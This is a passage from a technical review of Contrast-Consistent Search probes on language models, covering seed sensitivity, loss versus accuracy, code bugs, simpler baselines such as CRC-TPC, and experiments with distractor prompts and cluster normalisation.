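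CCS should be compared with untrained probes rather than with chance, because that comparison shows how much training improves the probe's score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a different control: it still trains the probe, but on randomly initialised copies of the language model. This measures how much the model's training adds to the information already present in the text. Neither control replaces the zero-shot baseline, because a probe can beat these controls and still score lower than prompting.

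### How can the test loss be bad and the accuracy good?

Roger also measured the CCS loss on test questions, which the original study had not reported. A probe that ignores its input and always outputs $p$ has a loss of

$$p^2 + (2p-1)^2.$$

A probe that gives every statement the same probability $p$ has its lowest CCS loss, 0.2, at $p = 0.4$. Trained CCS probes sometimes had a test loss above 0.2, so by their own training objective they did worse on new questions than this constant probe. Roger concluded that they had severely overfitted the training data. They often gave both members of a contrast pair a high probability, or both a low one.

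A probe can be accurate despite this because its answer depends only on which of the two probabilities is higher. Suppose a probe gives 0.99 to the true text and 0.90 to the false one. The consistency loss is $(0.99 - 0.10)^2 \approx 0.79$ and the confidence loss is $0.90^2 = 0.81$. Their sum is 1.60, eight times the loss of the constant probe, but the answer is correct.

Burns replied that he regards CCS mainly as a way of clustering answers and considers accuracy more important than loss. He added that users can train on the questions they care about, since the method needs no labels. This is a fair defence of the accuracy comparison. But the high test loss means we shouldn't read the probe's outputs as probabilities of truth, and that its accuracy on new questions doesn't show it has learned to give consistent outputs for them.

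### Did bugs affect the published figures?

Roger warned that both public versions of the original code, a GitHub repository and a zip file, contained major bugs. He described the zip file as the code behind the published experiments, so its bugs matter more for the 4-point figure. An unsigned list, *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, covers each version separately. In the repository, for example, the probe lacked its sigmoid function and the training loop had an indentation error. Anyone who tried to replicate CCS from the repository could have got misleading results.

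Most of the errors listed for the zip file would stop the program from running rather than change its results. The exception is that, for GPT-J, the code added a space and an end-of-text token after each answer when it should have added nothing. The probe reads the last token's hidden state, so it would have read the state at the added token instead of at the answer. Roger found that CCS on GPT-J can be sensitive to how the text ends, so GPT-J's 5.7-point gain is less certain than the others. It is unclear from the list whether fixing the error would raise or lower that gain.

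Another criticism on the list is that the code normalises the hidden states before splitting the data, so the test questions affected the means, though their labels did not. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), which Roger co-authored, gives later researchers a better, packaged implementation.

### Could these choices explain the gain?

The possible scoring problems could explain about 2 points of the 4-point mean gain, but probably not all of it. To resolve each doubt against the probe, we set GPT-J's gain to zero because of the bug, reduce T5's by 3.9 points (the extreme estimate for the sign), and use the decoder for UnifiedQA. The gains become −2.2 for RoBERTa, 2.2 for DeBERTa, 0 for GPT-J, 8.8 for T5 and 0.6 for UnifiedQA. The mean falls from 4.0 to 1.9 points and the median from 2.2 to 0.6.

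Almost all of the remaining gain comes from T5. None of these choices comes close to explaining its 12.7-point gain, but they affect how much of it we can attribute to CCS. Under the simple model above, random probes would match T5's calibrated zero-shot accuracy of 58.8% if the correct answer accounted for about 7% of the variance. The original study didn't test random probes, so some of T5's advantage over prompting may have been available without training a probe.

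## How much does the probe's accuracy change with the random seed and the prompt wording?

On easy datasets, changing the random seed has almost no effect on CCS. On harder ones, one seed can produce a probe that gets 90% of the questions right while another produces one that does no better than guessing. In the original study, prompt wording affected the probe about half as much as it affected zero-shot answers, but the probe had trained on all the wordings at once.

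### How much does the seed matter?

Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes from 30 random seeds on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. Each text ended in an answer followed by a full stop, and they trained separate probes on the hidden states of these two tokens. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over seeds, in per cent.

| Dataset | Answer token | Full stop |
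|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Amazon | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| IMDB | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| ent_bank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

The first three datasets contain simple factual statements. SNLI and ent_bank, like RTE, are about whether one text follows from another.

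At the answer token, the seed made no visible difference on the five datasets where CCS did best. On the other four, the standard deviation was between 6 and 14 points. A later comparison by Schouten and Bloem shows how uneven the results behind an average can be. Across 30 seeds for SNLI at the answer token, the worst probe was useless, with 49% accuracy, while the median was 86% and the best was 90%.

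The two sets of results differ on ent_bank. The mean reported above is 79%, with a standard deviation of 10, but accuracy in the later comparison ranges only from 84% to 87%. Runs can't average 79% if the worst of them scored 84%, so the figures must come from different runs. Schouten and Bloem don't explain the change. The most likely reason is that the later runs used a modified training procedure, also tested in the paper, that fixes the length of the weight vector at one and removes directions in which the training hidden states don't vary. This version scored 94% on Amazon, the same as in the later comparison, while ordinary CCS scored 93%.

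It makes sense that removing those directions would reduce the effect of the seed. In plain gradient descent, each step changes the weights by adding multiples of the training hidden states. If there are fewer training texts than dimensions, part of the random starting weights is perpendicular to all of those hidden states, so training never changes it. This leftover part has no effect on the training loss but can add noise to the scores of new questions. (The optimiser that CCS normally uses rescales each weight separately, so the argument holds only approximately.)

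This can't be the only cause, though, because accuracy in the later comparison still ranges from 49% to 90% on SNLI at the answer token, and from 48% to 94% on ent_bank at the full stop.

How much could seeds have moved the original result? Four of these datasets (Amazon, IMDB, COPA and RTE) were also in the original study. Their standard deviations at the answer token are 0, 0, 6 and 6 points, which gives a root mean square of about 4.2. If the original study's datasets varied to the same extent, and each accuracy came from a single run, the standard deviations of the averages would be

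$$\frac{4.2}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points for one model}, \qquad \frac{4.2}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.6 \text{ points for all five}.$$

Seed variation could therefore explain a gain as small as UnifiedQA's 1.7 points, but is unlikely to explain the mean gain of 4.0. This is a rough estimate from a different model, and Schouten and Bloem did not run zero-shot prompting on Llama-2-7b.

### Does a low loss pick out accurate probes?

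Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and used the run with the lowest loss. To test robustness, Farquhar and colleagues reported results for all 50 seeds in each experiment in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. On Chinchilla-70B, they found that CCS varied more with the seed than two simpler unsupervised methods did. When they inserted irrelevant words or a character's opinion into the prompts, CCS's accuracies sometimes clustered around two separate values.

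Reporting every seed shows how reliable one run is, while keeping the lowest-loss run is closer to how someone would use CCS in practice. If loss and accuracy both vary roughly normally over seeds, the expected accuracy of the selected run is

$$m + 1.54\,\rho\,s,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over seeds, and $\rho$ is the correlation between low loss and high accuracy. The factor 1.54 is the average maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution.

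For COPA on Llama-2-7b, the mean accuracy is 59% and the standard deviation is 6 points. The selected run would score about 68% if the selection criterion correlated perfectly with accuracy, and 59%, the same as a random run, if there were no correlation. Averaged over the four shared datasets, a perfect correlation would add about 4.6 points, which is more than the whole gain over zero-shot prompting. If the selection works well, someone who trains CCS only once per dataset should expect a smaller gain than the published one.

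There are several reasons to doubt that a low loss indicates an accurate probe. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can reach zero loss while tracking any yes-no property of the questions. Roger found accurate probes with a high test loss, and in the UnifiedQA comparison by Fry and colleagues, the more confident probe on BoolQ was much less accurate. But none of these results come from comparing different seeds on the same data. A run that ends up at chance could still have a noticeably higher loss than the other nine, and the selection would then remove it. We don't know how much the selection helped, because Burns and colleagues don't report the accuracies of the runs they discarded, and the later studies of seeds don't report each run's loss alongside its accuracy.

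### When do different seeds find similar probes?

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger trained CCS with ten seeds on the same dataset and compared the directions of the resulting probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. The directions were similar across seeds for UnifiedQA, and for GPT-J on IMDB.

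Directions described as similar here can still be about 66 degrees apart, because Roger counts a cosine similarity of 0.4 as already quite high. It is high compared with chance, since two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude. That is 0.03 for UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 for GPT-J's 4,096.

Two probes can also point in very different directions and still be about equally accurate. Roger trained a series of CCS probes on the same data, requiring each direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, with all the selected datasets combined, accuracy fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second, and declined only slightly over 20 rounds. Burns suggested in reply that the true and false answers form two well-separated clusters, which many different planes can divide. In that case, a new seed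 could change the weights a lot without changing many answers.

Roger's results are compatible with the instability on Llama-2-7b, because he kept only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. In the original study, the supervised ceiling averaged 78.1% for GPT-J and 79.8% for RoBERTa, so several datasets for each model must have fallen below 90%. We can expect seeds to matter more on those datasets. Roger's comparison of seeds doesn't include zero-shot answers.

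### Can a closed-form solution remove the seed?

Schouten and Bloem rewrote the CCS objective as an eigenproblem, a standard matrix problem that software can solve directly, without random starting weights.

For a direction $\theta$, call the two scores in contrast pair $i$

$$a_i = \theta^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^+), \qquad b_i = \theta^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^-).$$

Schouten and Bloem leave out the constant term, so the probe's two probabilities add up to one if and only if $a_i + b_i = 0$. This condition is too easy to satisfy, because both scores, and therefore their sum, are close to zero in any direction where the hidden states hardly vary. They therefore require the sums to be small relative to the scores.

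One version uses a difference. Among all directions of length one, it finds the one that minimises

$$\sum_i (a_i+b_i)^2 - \sum_i (a_i^2+b_i^2) = 2\sum_i a_i b_i.$$

The right-hand side is very negative when the two scores in each pair are large and have opposite signs. We can write it as $\theta^\top M\theta$, with

$$M = \sum_i \Big(\tilde\phi(x_i^+)\,\tilde\phi(x_i^-)^\top + \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\,\tilde\phi(x_i^+)^\top\Big).$$

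Multiplying an eigenvector of $M$ by $M$ scales it by a number called its eigenvalue (a negative eigenvalue also reverses it). The minimum is at the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue, so the same data always give the same direction unless two eigenvalues tie for lowest. The sign is still ambiguous, because reversing $\theta$ changes the sign of both scores and leaves their product the same.

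The other version minimises a ratio:

$$\frac{\sum_i (a_i+b_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i^2+b_i^2)}.$$

The two versions can select different directions. Suppose one direction gives scores of 3 and −2 for every pair, and another gives 0.3 and −0.3. The difference is −12 per pair for the first direction and −0.18 for the second, so the difference version selects the first. The ratio is about 0.08 for the first and 0 for the second, so the ratio version selects the second.

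Schouten and Bloem compared both versions with 30 CCS runs per dataset. The table gives the percentage accuracies at the answer token, with our averages in the last row.

| Dataset | CCS, worst | CCS, median | CCS, best | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Translations | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
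| Amazon | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| IMDB | 86 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 |
| ent_bank | 84 | 86 | 87 | 84 | 86 |
| SNLI | 49 | 86 | 90 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA | 51 | 55 | 68 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE | 46 | 50 | 61 | 50 | 50 |
| **Mean** | 78.7 | 84.0 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 82.1 |

The closed-form methods are about as accurate as a typical CCS run, but their accuracy doesn't vary with the random seed, so there is no risk of an unusually bad run. At the full stop, their averages are 83.9% and 83.7%, compared with a CCS median of 83.6%.

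The eigenvalues may also explain why seeds matter on some datasets. On Amazon, one eigenvalue is clearly larger in magnitude than the rest, so one direction separates the contrast pairs much better than any other. On SNLI, the eigenvalues are closer together, a pattern Schouten and Bloem saw on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. If several directions satisfy the objective almost equally well, the starting weights can determine which one training finds.

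On COPA, the strongest of those competing directions (the top eigenvector) mostly separated unpleasant events, such as dinner guests going hungry, from pleasant ones, such as guests being gracious. The second eigenvector identified the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run. But choosing the second eigenvector required labels or a close look at the examples, so 70% isn't a fair figure for an unsupervised method.

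### Does prompt wording affect the probe less than zero-shot answers?

For each model and dataset, Burns and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across prompt templates, in percentage points, then averaged it over datasets. The comparison includes the zero-shot baseline.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| DeBERTa | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-J | 5.2 | 2.5 |
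| T5 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| UnifiedQA | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| **Mean of these five** | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The probe's accuracy varied less than zero-shot accuracy on all five models included in the mean, but not on T0. T0's training on many differently worded prompts may have made its answers less sensitive to wording.

But the two methods used the templates differently. Burns and colleagues centred the hidden states separately for each template, trained one probe on all of a dataset's templates together, and then tested it on each template. The zero-shot answer to a prompt used only that prompt, so no comparable step reduced the differences between templates.

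If they had trained a separate probe for each template, differences between training runs would have added to the spread. We can estimate how much from the seed results. Suppose the pooled probe has a spread of 3.2 points on every dataset, and separate training adds the independent seed variation that Schouten and Bloem measured at the answer token. On Amazon and IMDB, the spread would stay at 3.2. On COPA and RTE, it would rise to

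$$\sqrt{3.2^2 + 6^2} = 6.8.$$

The average over these four datasets would be 5.0 points. By this estimate, pooling accounts for 1.8 points of the 2.9-point difference between the two methods, or about 60%. The estimate assumes that seeds vary as much on the original models as on Llama-2-7b, and it ignores the selection of the lowest-loss run. If that selection works well, pooling accounts for less of the difference.

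Other probes trained on the pooled templates also varied less than zero-shot answers, with a spread of 2.4 points for the supervised ceiling and 4.1 for CRC-TPC. So a smaller spread doesn't require the consistency loss. These figures fit the pooling explanation, but the hidden states may also depend less on wording than the output probabilities do.

The choice of sign could also make the probe's accuracy appear to vary less. If the researchers chose the sign separately for each template, accuracies of 46% and 54% would both become 54%. For a probe at chance, this would reduce the standard deviation by about 40%. The effect could matter for GPT-J and RoBERTa, where CCS was close to chance on average, but would hardly matter for UnifiedQA, where its accuracy was 82.1%.

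Burns and colleagues also trained probes on one template and tested them on all the templates for the same dataset. They trained on as few as one contrast pair and averaged over 32 random samples. The probes often did well with little data, though results with a single pair varied greatly between datasets. This suggests that a probe can work on wordings it wasn't trained on. But the researchers chose the training template with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which requires labels, and they plotted the results without giving a new figure for the spread. The missing test is to train a probe on each template separately and measure its accuracy on that template.

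Farquhar and colleagues compared probes trained on one template with probes trained on several, and found no major difference in accuracy. On BoolQ, a single template was slightly worse for Chinchilla-70B and T5. On IMDB, it was slightly better for Chinchilla-70B, and accuracy varied less between seeds. On DBpedia-14, it was slightly better for T5. The probe's average accuracy therefore doesn't seem to depend much on whether it is trained on one template or several. We can't infer much from this about how accuracy varies across templates, since training on several can make accuracies more even without raising their average.

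A smaller spread helps someone who must pick a template without labels, but a larger spread puts the best template further above the average. If accuracies vary normally over nine templates, the best one should be about 1.49 standard deviations above the mean. That gives roughly 76.3% for zero-shot prompting and 76.0% for CCS, so choosing the best template for each method would erase CCS's average gain. On T5, CCS would keep a gain of about 8 points. Finding the best template requires labels, and part of its advantage would be luck on the test questions, but the calculation shows how much the 4-point figure depends on averaging over templates.

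### What happens with other natural prompts?

The templates in the original study mostly ask the same question in different words. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* tested a larger change to the prompt on TruthfulQA. Each prompt showed a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. Adding "True" or "False" at the end created the contrast pair.

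Farquhar and colleagues used three versions of the prompt. The default had no introduction. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to read the question literally, research the answer carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt described a Professor Smith who had been given the same instructions. They took this text from the original TruthfulQA paper to test wording that people already used.

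On Chinchilla-70B, the unsupervised methods were less accurate with the default prompt than with the other two. The difference was largest for the two simpler methods, which are based on principal components and clustering. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list them. The differences between prompts were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. On the original T5, accuracy stayed mostly at chance with all three prompts.

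Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for finding a model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions, and that we have no principled way to choose the right prompt. The second point is hard to dispute if there are no labels. The first is less certain, because the instructions might change what the model computes about each answer. Burns and colleagues say that CCS works only if the model is actively evaluating whether the text is true, and a prompt that warns against myths could make this more likely.

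A supervised probe could help separate these explanations. If it were equally accurate on new questions with all three prompts, the information would be present with each prompt and the unsupervised methods would sometimes be failing to find it. Farquhar and colleagues trained supervised probes but report their accuracy on the training questions. A classifier with thousands of weights can fit a small training set very well even if it does poorly on new questions, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

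The experiment also didn't test zero-shot prompting with the three versions, so we can't tell whether the gain over prompting would grow or shrink. The baseline might well have changed too, because the professor text improved models' written answers in TruthfulQA's experiments.

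## Is the consistency objective what produces the gain?

Most of the gain doesn't depend on the consistency objective. In the original experiments, CRC-TPC, a simpler method with no consistency loss, averaged 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS and 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting. CRC-TPC therefore achieved 2.9 of the 4.0 points that CCS gained over zero-shot prompting. The objective matters more when the probe reads a full stop after the answer instead of the answer. CRC-TPC then falls close to chance on some datasets where CCS stays above 90%.

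### How much do simpler methods gain?

Besides CRC-TPC, Burns and colleagues tested a variant called CRC-BSS ("bimodal salience search"). It uses the same differences between hidden states but looks for a direction along which those differences form two separate groups. The table gives percentage accuracies, averaged over datasets and templates.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CRC-TPC | CRC-BSS | CCS |
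|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 62.1 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 71.5 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| **Mean of these five** | 67.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 90.5 | 65.3 | 79.0 | 77.6 |

The simpler methods gain most on the same two models as CCS. T5 accounts for 64% of CRC-TPC's total gain, compared with 63% of CCS's, and GPT-J accounts for most of the rest. The median gain over zero-shot prompting is 1.4 points for CRC-TPC, 1.6 for CRC-BSS and 2.2 for CCS.

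CCS beats CRC-TPC by 1.1 points, which is about one standard error by our earlier rough estimate for a difference between two accuracies. CCS could also keep the run with the lowest loss out of ten, while CRC-TPC has only one solution.

CRC-TPC did far worse than CCS only on T0, where it trailed by 12.3 points. But CRC-BSS, which also has no consistency loss, scored slightly higher than CCS on T0. So T0's hidden states probably did contain a useful direction, but it wasn't the one with the most variance.

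Scott Emmons (2023) drew attention to these results in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*. CCS combines contrast pairs with a loss function, and Emmons had repeatedly heard other researchers credit the loss but almost never the pairs. He argued that the pairs produce almost all of the accuracy, because standard unsupervised methods do about as well as CCS when applied to the pairs.

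The share of CCS's performance that CRC-TPC achieves depends on the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues cite Emmons's estimate that CRC-TPC is 97–98% as effective as CCS, but on that scale a coin toss is already 70% as effective. CRC-TPC achieves 95% of CCS's improvement over 50% accuracy and 74% of its improvement over zero-shot prompting.

Other experiments support Emmons. The random-probe floor showed that contrast pairs, centring and the choice of sign can lift even an untrained probe well above 50%. On Chinchilla-70B, an autoregressive model from 2022, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues report in an Alignment Forum post that k-means, a standard clustering method, did roughly as well as CCS and often had higher mean accuracy. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced labels in the training data harm both CCS and other methods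 based on contrast pairs.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and CRC-TPC gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with their accuracies would. This is weaker evidence, because any two classifiers that read the same hidden states are likely to get the same hard questions wrong.

### Does CRC-TPC really ignore consistency?

CRC-TPC has no consistency loss, but its use of differences gives it a similar preference. As before, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts in pair $i$ along some direction. CRC-TPC looks for the direction that maximises the average of

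$$(a_i - b_i)^2 = (a_i^2 + b_i^2) - 2a_ib_i.$$

Laurito and colleagues point out that the two parts correspond to the two terms of the CCS loss. The first part resembles confidence because it is large when the scores are far from zero, and the second resembles consistency because it is positive when the scores have opposite signs. So Emmons's results show that the special loss function is unnecessary, but not that the opposition between the two answers is unimportant.

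CRC-TPC can also let large scores make up for a lack of consistency. Suppose one direction gives a pair scores of 3 and −2, and another gives it 6 and 1. The squared difference is 25 for both, so CRC-TPC rates the two directions equally on this pair. A CCS probe with these scores would have a loss of about 0.02 in the first case and 1.07 in the second, where it gives both answers a high probability.

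This weakness shows up in Schouten and Bloem's (2023) experiments on Llama-2-7b. They read the hidden states at the answer and at the full stop after it. The CCS figures below are medians over 30 seeds, and we calculated the averages.

| Dataset | CRC-TPC, answer | CCS, answer | CRC-TPC, full stop | CCS, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 56 | 92 |
| Translations | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
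| Cities | 99 | 99 | 51 | 98 |
| Amazon | 94 | 94 | 53 | 93 |
| IMDB | 87 | 87 | 87 | 88 |
| ent_bank | 82 | 86 | 86 | 93 |
| SNLI | 77 | 86 | 81 | 85 |
| COPA | 54 | 55 | 49 | 47 |
| RTE | 49 | 50 | 58 | 57 |
| **Mean** | 82.2 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 83.6 |

CCS leads by 1.8 points at the answer and by 14.7 at the full stop. Nearly all of the larger gap comes from the Comparisons, Cities and Amazon datasets.

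The differences at the full stop did contain the correct answers for these three datasets, but in directions with less variance. The second principal component was 97% accurate on Cities and 92% on Amazon, and the fourth was 94% accurate on Comparisons. Schouten and Bloem suggest that the first component had high variance overall without separating the two answers. Results from their eigenproblem method support this explanation. The version that keeps only the $-2a_ib_i$ part of the formula averaged 83.9% at the full stop, about the same as CCS.

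So a preference for opposite scores can be essential. It probably contributed much less to the original 4-point gain, because the prompts in that study normally ended with the answer and the probe read the last token. This makes the answer columns the closer comparison. Neither gap measures an advantage over zero-shot prompting.

### Which part of the CCS loss does the work?

Schouten and Bloem also trained CCS with only one of its two terms, on five datasets where the full method worked well. They used a symmetric confidence term, which is small when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0 or 1. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over seeds, in per cent.

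| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 |
| Translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 |
| Amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 |
| IMDB | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 |
| **Mean** | 95.6 | 93.8 | 65.4 |

The confidence term alone keeps almost all of the accuracy. Adding the consistency term raises mean accuracy by only 1.8 points, though it also makes the results steadier, especially on IMDB. The consistency term alone gives about 65% accuracy, within the range of untrained probes in other experiments.

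Confidence alone works, although some probes could satisfy that term by calling every text false. These probes can't, because they have no constant term and the centred hidden states in each group average zero, so the scores in each group also average zero.

The confidence term helps so much because it favours directions along which the hidden states vary widely. Suppose the centred hidden states typically lie about 5 units from zero along one direction and 0.1 units from zero along another. With a weight of 1, typical scores are ±5 in the first direction and ±0.1 in the second. The sigmoid turns 5 into a probability of 0.993 and 0.1 into 0.525. If both texts in a pair have the positive score in the second direction, their probabilities add up to 1.05, so the consistency loss is only 0.0025, although the probe has learned almost nothing about which answer is correct. The confidence loss is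 much larger, at 0.28. In the first direction, the confidence loss is close to zero when the two texts have opposite scores.

A probe could also become confident in the second direction with a weight of 50 instead of 1. But training changes the weights in small steps, and the same step changes the scores more in a direction where the hidden states vary a lot. The confidence term therefore makes training favour directions with high variance.

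Schouten and Bloem used IMDB to compare probes with the leading principal components of the hidden states. Probes trained only for consistency had almost no overlap with these components. Probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first component, and probes trained for both fell in between.

This helps explain why CCS and CRC-TPC perform similarly at the answer token. Both favour directions with high variance, and contrast pairs are built so that the correct answer accounts for much of that variance.

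In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry and colleagues replaced the CCS loss with one based on the sum and the difference of the two hidden states in each pair, with a hyperparameter controlling the balance between them. At one value, the new loss produced almost the same weights as CCS. At another, it reached a higher test accuracy, though this result is tentative, and Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe's outputs clustered around 0.5. This suggests that a trained probe can sort the answers well without producing confident probabilities. The comparison doesn't include zero-shot prompting.

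### Does a low loss mean that the probe has found the truth?

It doesn't, and Farquhar and colleagues give a short proof. Let $h(q)$ be any property of a question $q$ that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

The two probabilities add up to one, so the consistency loss is

$$\big[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big]^2 = 0.$$

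One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is

$$\min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0.$$

The probe's combined answer is $\tfrac12\big(h(q) + h(q)\big) = h(q)$. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and it answers "Yes" whenever the number of letters is even.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. For any trained probe and any other set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss, under the symmetric version of the loss. Replacing both of the trained probe's probabilities with one minus their value wherever it disagrees with those answers, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, produces this second probe.

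Neither theorem shows that CCS learns such probes in practice. The proofs allow a probe to assign any probabilities, but a real CCS probe can only apply a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the hidden state's values. With fewer training texts than dimensions, a linear probe can still usually fit almost any property that splits the questions evenly. But the original study had about 600 training questions per dataset and nine templates, which makes roughly 10,800 texts, compared with 1,024 dimensions for UnifiedQA and 4,096 for GPT-J. A linear probe couldn't fit an arbitrary property of that many texts.

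The theorems remove one argument for CCS. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the consistency conditions. If almost any property can satisfy them, the loss can't explain why CCS finds the correct answers. In their Alignment Forum post, Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS's success must depend on which of the many possible probes training tends to find, and that only experiments can settle this.

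According to Farquhar and colleagues, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and made the related argument that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth. Schouten and Bloem add that these failures occurred in several experimental settings, possibly because the probe had learned another feature whose values for "Yes" and "No" add up to one, such as the share of people who would give each answer.

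### What happens when the prompts contain a distraction?

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds such unwanted features. They took pairs of prompts about IMDB film reviews, one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative", and added the same irrelevant word to the end of both. The word was "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

On Chinchilla-70B, the unsupervised methods did well on the original prompts but fell to 50% accuracy on prompts modified by adding "Banana" or "Shed". CRC-TPC and k-means mostly separated the prompts by the added word instead. CCS's results depended on the seed, and a substantial number of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

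Readers of the Farquhar and colleagues post objected that this shouldn't be possible, because both texts in a pair contain the same added word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts the same probability and so have a high consistency loss. The explanation in the discussion is that the model also represents a combination of the answer and the added word, like the feature shown in the table.

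| End of the text | Value of the combined feature |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 1 |

This feature takes opposite values within every pair, as CCS requires. It averages 0.5 within each set of texts, "positive" and "negative", so centring doesn't remove it. A probe that uses it will put the "Banana" reviews in one group and the "Shed" reviews in the other.

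The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The researchers chose her opinion at random. On Chinchilla-70B, CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the sentiment of the review.

The probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the final word matched the one in her stated opinion.

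The effect also depended on the model and the dataset. The original T5 gave results similar to Chinchilla's on IMDB and BoolQ, but with lower accuracies. The random words had less effect on the instruction-trained T5-FLAN-XXL, although some CCS probes still found them. A single statement of Alice's opinion had too little effect on this model, so the researchers repeated it in several forms. With five statements, the unsupervised methods mostly predicted her opinion, though CCS still varied between seeds. With Chinchilla on DBpedia-14, CRC-TPC and k-means found the correct topic despite the random words.

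In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion about the text in question. The examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla matched her answers on company questions, while the other unsupervised methods stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this effect on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B (2023), most CCS probes stayed accurate and none consistently matched Alice's answers.

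The third experiment did include zero-shot prompting. Mistral-7B's zero-shot accuracy on company questions fell from 96% to 39% when the prompt showed Alice avoiding the correct answer, while CRC-TPC scored 100%. CRC-TPC is unsupervised, and it beat zero-shot prompting by this wide margin without a consistency loss. But the prompt asked the model to continue Alice's answers, so some of the drop in zero-shot accuracy came from the model imitating her correctly.

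### Can we remove the distractions?

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes a repair that starts by averaging the two hidden states in each pair. This should cancel most of the difference between the true and false texts and leave what they share. The method then clusters these averages, and it centres and rescales the hidden states separately within each cluster.

The table of combined values shows why this can work. If the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed", then in the "Banana" cluster every "positive" text has the value 1 and every "negative" text has the value 0, so subtracting the mean of each group removes the feature completely. The review's sentiment still varies within each cluster, so information about the correct answer remains.

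Laurito and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with IMDB reviews. They used the new normalisation only during training and ordinary normalisation on the test questions. The figures are percentage accuracies in predicting the true sentiment.

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CRC-TPC | 51 | 68 |
| CRC-TPC with cluster normalisation | 81 | 69 |
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77 | 77 |
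| Supervised ceiling | 94 | 85 |

For CCS, the repair closes about 59% of the gap to the supervised ceiling with random words and 72% with Alice's opinion. It helps CRC-TPC a lot with random words but hardly at all with Alice's opinion.

Zero-shot accuracy with Alice's opinion in the prompt was 59%. Ordinary CCS was 3 points worse than that, and the repaired version was 18 points better. The random words have no matching baseline because they come after the answer the model has to predict. Without them, zero-shot accuracy was 86%, higher than either repaired method reached with them. Laurito and colleagues mention no calibration of these baselines, so part of the 18-point gain could come from a poor threshold in the zero-shot baseline.

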